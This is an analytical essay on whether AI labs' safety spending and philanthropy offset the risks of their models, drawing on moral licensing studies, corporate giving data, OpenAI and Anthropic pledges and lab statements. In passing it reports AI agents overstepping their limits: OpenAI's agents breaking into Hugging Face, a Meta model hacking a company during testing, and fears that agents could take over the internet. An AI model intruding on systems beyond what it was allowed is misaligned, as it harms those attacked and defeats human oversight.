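This is some of the most useful evidence available because it measures real misconduct at work, and the company did the good deed. But the misconduct harmed the employer, not the public. A worker who hears that the boss gives money away may conclude that the boss is rich, or too lenient to check the work, or should have spent the money on wages. None of these thoughts would make an engineer more willing to endanger the public.

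Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite when they asked full-time American employees how they would treat an employer with a programme of good works. The employees said they would be less likely to lie to it, apparently because they would feel worse about cheating a company that was doing good. People often describe themselves as better than they are, so List and Momeni's record of what workers did deserves more weight. But it is one experiment, in a field where single experiments have often proved unreliable.

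### From students to a lab's release decision

Labs do much of their good in public. They publish safety research, announce donations and describe their precautions when they release a model, and journalists, officials and rivals read the results. Rotella and colleagues found licensing under roughly these conditions, so the failed online replications aren't enough to dismiss the possibility that it happens in labs.

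However, the people who see the good deed may not see the bad one. Thousands of people may read a lab's paper on detecting deceptive models, while only a dozen know that the lab cut a week from testing its latest model. If licensing works by making observers more tolerant, it should have little effect on a shortcut that outsiders will never hear about. It should matter more in the meeting where managers approve the shortcut. An engineer with a long record of caution knows she can say "I think it's ready" without her colleagues wondering whether she is careless.

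Outside critics are also more skeptical than an experimenter meeting a student for the first time. Many already distrust the labs, and some respond to a safety announcement by looking harder at what the lab does next. A lab that expects this scrutiny has less to gain from its good reputation.

The gap in stakes is much wider. Participants in these experiments gave up a few dollars, answered a question about an imaginary factory, or did a routine job badly. None put a stranger's life at risk, and none was a firm deciding whether to impose a catastrophic risk on the public. Rotella and colleagues expect licensing to make conduct only slightly worse, and remark that nobody will steal a car because he has given to charity. An effect size of 0.51 measures how far people shift relative to the normal variation in a particular small task, and nobody knows how to convert that into percentage points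 of risk from an AI model.

A slight shift could still matter if the decision were close. Suppose a committee is judging a borderline model, its caution varies between occasions along a bell curve, and it would normally approve the release half of the time. A shift of 0.51 standard deviations would raise the approval rate to about 70 per cent, and a shift of 0.18 to 57 per cent. These figures assume that an effect measured in students minutes after a good deed also holds for a committee deliberating for weeks, which no experiment has tested. A committee may weaken the effect, since one member can object, or strengthen it if all the members take pride in the same research.

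A good deed can also precede a bad one without licensing it, because people sometimes do good in anticipation of doing something doubtful. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, told participants that they would face a situation in which they might look racist, for example by declining to hire a black candidate. This prospect led participants to take an earlier opportunity to show that they weren't racist. A lab planning a risky release might likewise publish its safety research the month before, and an outsider would see good work followed by a risky release, as licensing predicts. Experimenters can use random assignment to tell these explanations apart, but nobody assigns safety budgets to companies at random.

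## Company data: corporate giving beside corporate harm

Researchers who study large companies have to rely on records of the good and bad things those companies do, which analysts have kept since the early 1990s. The best known come from KLD, an American research firm that sold ratings to ethical investors. Each year its analysts checked every company against a list of strengths, such as generous giving to charity, and concerns, such as heavy fines for pollution. Researchers add up the strengths to measure "corporate social responsibility" and the concerns to measure "corporate social irresponsibility".

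The two totals make a ledger that an outsider keeps, which is an improvement on Swaggi's. But the ticks don't measure how large the good or the harm is. A company may get one tick for a concern whether it harmed a dozen people or a thousand, so the totals can show that good and harm occur together, but not that the good is large enough to make up for the harm.

### Good companies, bad companies and companies that are both

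Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, followed nearly 3,000 publicly traded companies over fifteen years and found that when companies do more harm, they also do more good. The pattern was stronger in industries whose harms attract more public scrutiny. Companies whose record on the environment, human rights or community relations raised concerns tended to do good in the same area. Companies whose governance raised concerns tended to do good in other areas, which looks more like Swaggi's favours to his neighbours.

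Ormiston and Wong (2013), in *License to Ill*, looked at the opposite order. Among 49 Fortune 500 companies, those that had behaved more responsibly went on to behave more irresponsibly. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a public show of being moral. Ormiston and Wong think leaders gain moral credits from responsible behaviour and spend them on treating employees, customers or neighbours worse. Theirs is the only one of these studies designed to look for licensing, but 49 firms is a small sample, and dividing the firms by their chief executives' character leaves even fewer in each group.

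In 2016, Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal used up to nineteen years of data on more than 4,500 firms to try to separate four explanations of how companies' good works relate to profit. A company may do good because it has money to spare, or because doing good is part of running a business well and pays for itself. It may also do good as penance for past harm, or as insurance, so that customers and investors will be more forgiving if it causes harm later. Kang and colleagues estimated how responsibility, irresponsibility and financial performance each followed from earlier levels of all three, which let them compare the four explanations in one model.

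The results supported penance and good management and gave little support to the other two, but penance didn't restore a company's financial performance. Gilroy (2016), in *Corporate social responsibility*, summarised the finding for Germann's university as showing that good works are good for the bottom line but don't wash away a firm's sins. The study measured only financial recovery, though, which depends on investors and customers, and the people the company harmed may be neither.

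### Repair or licence?

The companies in Kotchen and Moon's study seem to be making amends, and those in Ormiston and Wong's seem to be using up credit, but both studies could be describing the same companies. Imagine an oil firm that has a spill in 2001, pays to restore a wetland in 2002 and has another spill in 2003. The restoration could be read as amends for the first spill or as licence for the second. Given a long run of alternating harm and good, a statistical model can estimate which link is stronger, but it can't show why the managers paid for the restoration. They may have felt guilty about the first spill, wanted goodwill because they expected the second, or planned the restoration years before either.

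Company size can also make giving and harm rise together. A company that doubles in size has more factories to pollute rivers and more money for charity, and it attracts more attention from analysts, who then record more of both its good and bad conduct. Researchers can adjust for size and for other lasting differences between companies, but not for everything that changes within a company from one year to the next, such as a new chief executive who expands fast and gives generously. Kotchen and Moon claimed a "causal relationship" in the abstract of their paper's first version, but used the more cautious "relationship" in the version published the next year.

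A database can even get the order of events wrong, because it dates a concern from when analysts learn of it. The review *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* cites Volkswagen, whose widely praised reports on making its cars greener came before the scandal over its diesel engines. But Volkswagen had been fitting American diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests since the 2009 model year, and regulators exposed it only in 2015. A database would therefore show six years of praise before the misconduct, although the company was cheating throughout and the green reports may have helped to hide it.

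One way around these problems is to study damage to a company's reputation whose timing the company did not choose. *Hacking Global Reputations*, by Akey, Lewellen and Liskovich, used attacks by hackers and found that companies invest in social responsibility as a result of the damage. This is better evidence of repair than a correlation between harm and good, but a company may want to repair its reputation whether or not anyone there feels guilty. An equally good test of licensing would need a good deed whose timing the company did not choose, and those are harder to find. List and Momeni's experiment came close, but it tested workers, not the managers who decide how much risk a company takes.

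Newer research mostly no longer treats the two stories as competing. Jackson, Bartosch and Costas (2025), in *Corporations As Arenas of Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, argue that responsibility can begin as an ethical response to past misconduct and later enable new kinds of misconduct. *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance* (2024) predicts that a good record softens the reaction to ordinary failures but may give no protection when the failure concerns what the company is known for. If so, when a lab is known for safety, the public might forgive an outage or a billing mistake but not an unsafe model.

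All of this evidence concerns ordinary companies with ordinary harms. It makes a correlation between giving and harm unsurprising, but an outsider cannot tell from an AI company's large gift alone which explanation applies. When the OpenAI Foundation announced a billion dollars in grants in March 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that lawsuits were accusing AI chatbots of worsening mental health crises. The grants might have been a response to such complaints, but OpenAI had promised much larger sums the previous autumn.

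### The country's largest charity

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a for-profit company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26 per cent. The Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to reduce AI's dangers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money.

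The OpenAI Foundation set its first spending target in 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Part of this would count toward the $25 billion. The resilience programme was to start with AI's effects on children, defences against biological threats, and AI model safety, which includes paying for independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

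The Foundation's tax filing shows that it ended 2025 with about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year's end. That ratio is a little unfair, since the Foundation started the year with only $14 million on hand and completed the restructuring in late October.

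Spending grew quickly in 2026. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It met Taylor's target early, if approvals count, but $1 billion is only about 0.6 per cent of the assets in the filing. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets a year. That would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

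It is harder to find out how much goes to AI safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* recounts that the Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April. In June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first resilience grants, worth more than $130 million, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). That figure covers model safety, biological and cyber defences, and work on young people, without a breakdown. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million that went to 163 community groups in October, including arts organizations and local newsrooms.

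Even if all of the $130 million had gone to model safety, it would be less than 0.1 per cent of the Foundation's assets. But outside safety research is a small field, so even a small share of those assets can be a lot of money to the groups that receive it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

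OpenAI's shareholders can't count the nonprofit's whole 26 per cent stake as a gift from them. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI before the restructuring, and charity law doesn't let a charity simply hand its property to investors. The stake is therefore at least partly what the nonprofit kept, or received in exchange for what it gave up.

### Eighty per cent, if they still want to

In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's seven co-founders would personally give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He gave inequality as the reason. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and he feared a concentration of wealth that would "break society". He didn't offer the money as compensation for the risk of catastrophe, so the pledge counts as moral credit against that risk only if someone uses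 it that way.

Anthropic had to describe the pledges in its IPO prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that aren't legally binding. Their timing, amounts and recipients are undecided, so nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share.

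Most of the founders' shares are locked up until as late as November 2027. The restriction may end sooner, after the company's results for the third quarter of that year, and some shares may be free after about six months. At least one co-founder planned to donate within weeks of the listing, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. In the same report, the historian Benjamin Soskis says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

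The founders would lose little of their power by giving the shares away. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder could give away up to 98 per cent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and still keep their part in that vote. However, a separate trust has the authority to appoint most of the board.

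In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which might give to charities or directly pay groups such as workers displaced by AI. Anthropic says it will keep its safety research inside the company instead, because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It also matches shares that its employees give away, at up to three for one.

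| Source of money | What it has promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience, with no timetable | $41 million granted in 2025; $1 billion approved and several hundred million paid in 2026, across all programmes |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price | Revocable; most shares locked for up to a year |
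| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $74 billion four days after the listing | Shares transferred; no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic's employees and the company match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees unable to give most of their shares until spring 2027 |

The Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic says this makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving. But unlike a private foundation, the Fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, described the drawback in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*: "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised a regular report on its public benefit work, which will help, but Anthropic will write the report itself.

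### When the gift is a share of the company

Almost all of this money is stock in the companies that build the models, so its value can change even when the donors' commitments don't. In October, Sataua valued the Anthropic founders' pledge at about $79 billion, using the price from the last private sale of shares. A month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion because investors were willing to pay more for Anthropic. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares lost about $20 billion in value between the first trade, at $111.50, and the close two sessions later, at $87.64.

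OpenAI's figures are just as sensitive. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026 and at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If the Foundation still held 26 per cent, that rise would have added about $100 billion to its assets, a hundred times what it approved in grants over the same months. Its actual gain was probably smaller, because selling shares to new investors reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own.

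Anthropic has tied the size of its fund to the company's value. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund for every 50 per cent rise in its value above a baseline, which is reportedly the offer price. At $124.50 a share, 50 per cent above the offer price, the fund could hold 7 per cent of the company instead of 5, and its stake would be worth 2.1 times what it was at the offer price. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because the more it grows, the larger the share it can dedicate to the public.

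For someone who only wants more money for good causes, it is one. For someone keeping a ledger, it means that the same activity fills both columns. Let *V* be the company's value, *s* the share of it given away, *b* the good that each dollar does, and *h* the expected harm from the company's models for each dollar of its value. The balance is then

(*s* × *b* − *h*) × *V*.

If *s*, *b* and *h* stay the same, growth enlarges any surplus or deficit but can't turn a deficit into a surplus. Anthropic's formula could help, because it raises *s* as *V* rises. But *h* may also rise if the company grows by building more capable and more dangerous models, or fall if it grows by selling already safe models to more customers. Market value is a poor guide to risk, and we can't infer anything about the balance from the company's growth until somebody has estimated *h*.

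A gift of shares is also worth least when people would most need it. If an Anthropic model disabled a country's hospitals and the share price halved, the Fund would lose half its value just as the victims were looking for help. Ordinary insurers avoid this problem by holding assets that don't lose value whenever their customers have accidents. A donor can avoid it too by selling shares early and giving cash, or by letting a charity sell them. The value of the gift then no longer depends on what the company does next, though founders under a lock-up mostly can't do this yet.

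Recipients also come to depend on the share price. Stan describes much of the next wave of money for AI safety research as held up until the AI companies go public. A nonprofit that criticises frontier labs may therefore lose funding if investors take the criticism seriously, even if nobody threatens it.

### Who would have had the money otherwise?

A donor could reasonably reply that customers want AI, that somebody will get rich from selling it, and that if Anthropic's founders had stayed out, the money would have gone to other people, most of whom would have given less. Rich people vary a great deal in how much they give. The New Indian Express contrasts the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie, who gave away most of his fortune, with the railroad owner Cornelius Vanderbilt, who gave comparatively little.

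The gain from having Anthropic's founders in the business is only the giving that would not have happened without them, so it depends on which company would have won Anthropic's customers instead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* puts the share of Anthropic that will go to public purposes at roughly 20 per cent, counting the founders, the employees and the Fund. If the customers had gone to OpenAI, about a quarter of the resulting rise in share value would have belonged to a charity anyway. If they had gone to a company whose owners planned to keep everything, the whole 20 per cent would be extra.

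The reply also limits how much credit the donors can take for their giving. If rivals would have built the same systems and earned the same money, the founders may have added little risk, but they also didn't create the fortune and only directed it somewhere better. If their company did create new wealth, by making AI arrive sooner or work better, they can take credit for all of the giving, but they are also responsible for the risk that came with it.

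In either case, the reply is a good reason to give the money away once they have it, but giving it away doesn't make the models any safer.

### A billion dollars the health officials didn't want

In September 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which would fund research on ending smoking. Its first president, Derek Yach, was a credible choice because he had helped develop the international treaty on tobacco control while working at the World Health Organization (WHO).

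About two weeks later, the WHO said it would not work with the foundation and urged governments to refuse as well. The treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests, and the WHO thought the source of the money created a clear conflict of interest. Philip Morris also sold heated tobacco devices as an alternative to cigarettes, so research into alternatives might increase its sales. The WHO added that a company wanting a smoke-free world could support higher tobacco taxes and advertising bans, which are known to reduce smoking and which the industry had long fought.

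The foundation could hire scientists without the WHO's help, but it couldn't gain the credibility of a partnership with the leading health body, because the WHO refused. The refusal may have held back research that could have helped some of the roughly one billion people who smoke, and Yach argued much the same. The WHO in effect judged that giving the industry credibility would do more harm than losing the research. The foundation took a final payment from Philip Morris in 2023 and later changed its name.

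AI companies differ from Philip Morris in ways that favour them. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas most uses of an AI model are harmless and many are helpful. The WHO's complaint about lobbying also wouldn't fit Anthropic well. Canelakes reports that the company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But a lab that pays for research whose results could affect its sales has a similar conflict of interest, and it benefits in a similar way from a respected partner's name.

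The WHO could decline on the public's behalf because governments had made it responsible for health and given it a treaty to apply. No institution has that role for the people whom frontier AI puts at risk. The first $500,000 of a separate $50 million commitment by Anthropic went to a food bank, a homeless charity, a winter shelter and the San Francisco firefighters' toy programme. Any of these recipients could have returned the money for itself, but not on behalf of the people at risk.

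## Company statements: what AI labs claim for their safety work

Dario Amodei cited inequality as his reason for giving away most of his fortune. When he writes about the danger of AI, he points instead to Anthropic's safeguards, its influence on rivals and the revenue it has given up. OpenAI's leaders make similar arguments about their own company. Most of these arguments are claims of mitigation or comparisons with a baseline. The ledger excuse would be a claim that a lab's good works make up for the danger it creates. None of the statements below openly makes that claim, but a few come close.

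### Sorting the arguments

Amodei made his case in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), from September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from November. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Part 2. The table sorts typical passages from these essays, from OpenAI's set of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, and from *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 OpenAI text by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about AI far more capable than people.

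| Source | Argument | Kind of claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November | Whether anyone can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards | Mitigation | The safeguards make the model itself less dangerous |
| OpenAI, safety principles | Several layers of protection are safer than one | Mitigation | The same model would be riskier without them |
| Amodei, November | Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than "if we didn't exist" | Baseline | He compares the world with and without the company |
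| Altman and colleagues, 2023 | Stopping superintelligence might take "a global surveillance regime" | Baseline | They assume that somebody else would build it |
| OpenAI, November | AI is already helping to find treatments, and building must continue | Benefit of the product | The treatments don't make the model safer |
| Amodei, November | Anthropic has given up revenue and part of its lead | Evidence of trustworthiness, close to a ledger | He counts the cost to Anthropic, not the danger removed |

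The 2023 argument is incomplete. Even if nobody can stop superintelligence, it doesn't follow that OpenAI has to build it. OpenAI would also have to show that its involvement improves the result, as Amodei tries to show for Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mostly makes mitigation claims. It lists capability levels at which a model could do severe harm and describes protections for models that reach them. The February 2025 version adds that some protections benefit society much less unless other developers adopt them too, and that Google's adoption may depend on what those developers do. This is a baseline argument opposite to Anthropic's, because a careless rival becomes a reason for Google to do less.

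Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, commits the company to stop developing a model if it finds a critical risk it cannot reduce. That is mitigation too, though Meta says it considers a model's benefits along with its risks. Companies explain accidents differently. When a Meta model hacked another company during a security test in 2026, Meta cited a "misconfiguration" in testing by an outside firm, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That explanation may well be true, but it is closer to Sykes and Matza's denial of responsibility than to a claim about safety work.

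### The good the models do

Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and cite benefits to science, medicine, new businesses and national security. Helping to find drugs doesn't make a model less dangerous, but this benefit differs from a credit in a moral ledger because a lab can't deliver it without the model. Swaggi could have been kind to his neighbours without selling stolen coats. Surgeons, like the labs, justify risks by benefits that they can't deliver otherwise, but they have their patients' consent.

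The benefits of AI also justify some kinds of progress better than others. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to automating AI research, including alignment research, which aims to get AI to do what people would want. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would rather have models that are worse at improving AI and better at medical research. If labs can choose between the two, the promise of new medicines is a weak reason to build models that are better at improving AI, which are more dangerous.

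Pachocki comes close to citing an unrelated good. According to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, he says that OpenAI puts a lot of effort into bringing people benefits, such as by investing in ChatGPT's health information. But he adds that, however great the long-term promise, OpenAI should focus mostly on getting through the next few years safely. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026), he also thinks OpenAI needs its most advanced models to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, but that this need cannot justify reckless progress.

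### The race to the top

Anthropic's main argument is that its example makes other labs safer. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and describes three ways it works. Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which gives rivals a reason to match them. Anthropic's published analyses of risk also help the public oversee the whole industry. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

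There is some evidence for Amodei's theory. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels without strong enough safeguards. The two companies may have had other reasons, such as government pressure, but the theory predicts this kind of imitation.

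Amodei admits a tension in the theory. Anthropic's example has more force when the company is in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival that meets those standards will still be dangerous.

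He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can run the race to the top from second place, though less effectively. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's example lowers catastrophe risk by 3 percentage points if the company is second and by 4 if it is first, but that taking the lead adds 2 points by making everyone hurry. The risk would then be 1 point lower if Anthropic stayed second. So evidence that rivals copy Anthropic doesn't show that Anthropic needs the most capable model.

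Amodei tells people who want Anthropic to stop altogether that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. The first reason is a serious objection to Anthropic stopping alone, because customers would move to other companies and research would continue elsewhere. The danger could rise if those companies were less careful.

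But the objection is weaker against slowing down, and it doesn't apply to a halt that everyone joins. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, his case would depend on his rivals, and an enforceable treaty could remove it. If he said no, he would be relying on the benefits and his confidence in safe development, and he would have to justify the risk even if Anthropic had no competitors.

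In a September post, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". A lab that accepts this can't defend a reckless release by pointing out that a rival was about to do the same.

### What the labs say they gave up

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is the closest he comes to Swaggi's good column. Just before this, he writes that the company's record "validates the overall strategy", so he seems to be citing the sacrifices as evidence that Anthropic can be trusted to pursue a risky plan responsibly. That is legitimate in principle, because a company that cared only about profit would not have made these sacrifices, so they help outsiders predict what Anthropic will do next.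 Amodei does not use them to offset the remaining danger by arguing that it is acceptable because Anthropic has given up so much.

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly because Amodei feared starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME reported that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and that many people in AI safety saw it as a sign that the company put safety before money. They had good reason to, but the public may have gained only a few months' delay. Counting the billions as moral credit would measure Anthropic's loss rather than how much safer anyone became.

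Anthropic made a smaller sacrifice that could have protected people more when it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025 its safety team warned Amodei that the model, which was nearly ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, although he was closing a large funding round and rivals were preparing their own releases, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The tests count as mitigation, however much the company sacrificed to run them, because it could have fixed any real danger they found before release.

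OpenAI's leaders use their sacrifices to argue for common rules. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they say that the company accepted a real competitive disadvantage when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that shared standards would stop cautious labs from falling behind. In November Pachocki published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, which he considers a useful measure of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that publishing them helps competitors but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern. In both cases, OpenAI's willingness to accept a competitive disadvantage shows that it takes its own proposal seriously.

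Amodei's account of sacrifice fits awkwardly with the race to the top. That race works because responsible practices win staff and customers, and the more they win, the less a company sacrifices by adopting them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and a company can lose its lead through a delay even while its shares rise. Still, outsiders can infer less about a company's motives from caution that benefits it than from caution that harms it.

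Labs also cite the share of their effort that goes to safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security after the Hugging Face attack. These shares are evidence of a lab's priorities but weak evidence of how much danger remains, just as a factory that spends a quarter of its budget on filters may still pollute more than a smaller one that spends a tenth.

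### Amodei's concession on pace

Directly after describing Anthropic's safety efforts in his September essay, Amodei writes that fully addressing the risks requires "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement". He gives two reasons for having changed his mind. First, AI now does more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, so progress has become much faster. Second, he thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable and no better aligned. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents could take over the whole internet.

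The reasoning is easier to follow with two quantities. Let *C* be the capability of the newest models, and let *S* be the highest capability that existing safeguards can handle. The danger depends on the gap,

*C* − *S*,

which shrinks only while *S* rises faster than *C*. Suppose, in made-up units, that safety work raises *S* by 3 a year while capabilities work raises *C* by 5. The gap grows by 2 a year. If the lab doubles its progress on safety to 6, the gap starts to shrink, but it grows again if AI-assisted research pushes capabilities up by 8. A lab can therefore do more and better safety work every year and still become more dangerous.

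More money may not be enough to keep up, because some safety work takes time. Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that this gives human researchers more time to study the new model before it contributes to the next. AI can help with safety research too, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki doubts it will speed up alignment and monitoring enough to match the possible acceleration in training. In September he had written that no lab had solved these problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*.

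In his statement, Amodei concedes that safety spending alone does not justify accelerating AI development. A lab that keeps speeding up can't answer criticism just by citing its safety budget, however large. It needs another argument for its pace, most likely that rivals would go just as fast without it.

He doesn't concede that Anthropic was wrong to move quickly in the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He accepts that the pace must come down, though he doesn't propose to stop training. That autumn, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

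### Who gains from the warnings?

Some critics think the labs have commercial reasons for talking about danger. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says that calls for caution seem meant to win over investors before the companies go public. He also thinks large labs can use safety to shut out smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, takes the threat of extinction seriously but fears that the companies' talk will use up the political will to address it.

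An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that it began supporting regulation to sell shares, although a company can profit from a belief it has long held. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the recent pause in training. Both companies answered a question about their motives by citing past conduct, so they were offering evidence that they can be trusted, not claiming that good conduct offsets risk.

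Neither reply answers a more specific complaint from Conrad Stosz, who once led the American government's AI testing centre. He notes that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency and were choosing their own evaluators instead. Amodei partly addressed this in November by calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

According to Inc. Russia, Altman said on a podcast in July that much of the concern about AI safety was justified, but that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for putting control in a few hands. OpenAI's plans also invite suspicion, because in June the company endorsed slowing frontier development "when needed" in the same post that made building an automated AI researcher one of its main goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* found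 this combination somewhat awkward.

A company's statement can be true even if its motive is selfish. If independent tests show that a model's safeguards work, it hardly matters whether the company built them to protect the public or to raise its share price. Motives matter more when a lab cites its sacrifices, because the sacrifices are supposed to show its character. They also matter to the baseline argument, which depends on the lab being more careful than whoever would replace it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agrees with OpenAI's warnings but says they may look like self-interested hype unless the company discloses more about its reasons, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. The data that Pachocki published in November was a step toward that disclosure.

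### Promises to stop

Both companies also make a promise that doesn't fit Swaggi's ledger, in which a large enough good can outweigh any harm. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if it would make people lose control of the future, and they want other frontier labs to promise the same, The Free Press Journal reports. Under these promises, no amount of research or charity would entitle a lab to continue once its condition for stopping was met.

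However, the companies themselves judge whether they have reached that point, and each has a great deal of money at stake in the answer. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects he would notice and stop if it couldn't.

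## Company records: pledges, staff, computing power and delays

A lab's promise to spend is easier for outsiders to check than a promise to stop, if the lab says how much it will spend, on what and by when. They can't test a promise to stop until the lab ought to stop. In July 2023 OpenAI made a spending promise that seemed precise enough to check.

### Twenty per cent of what?

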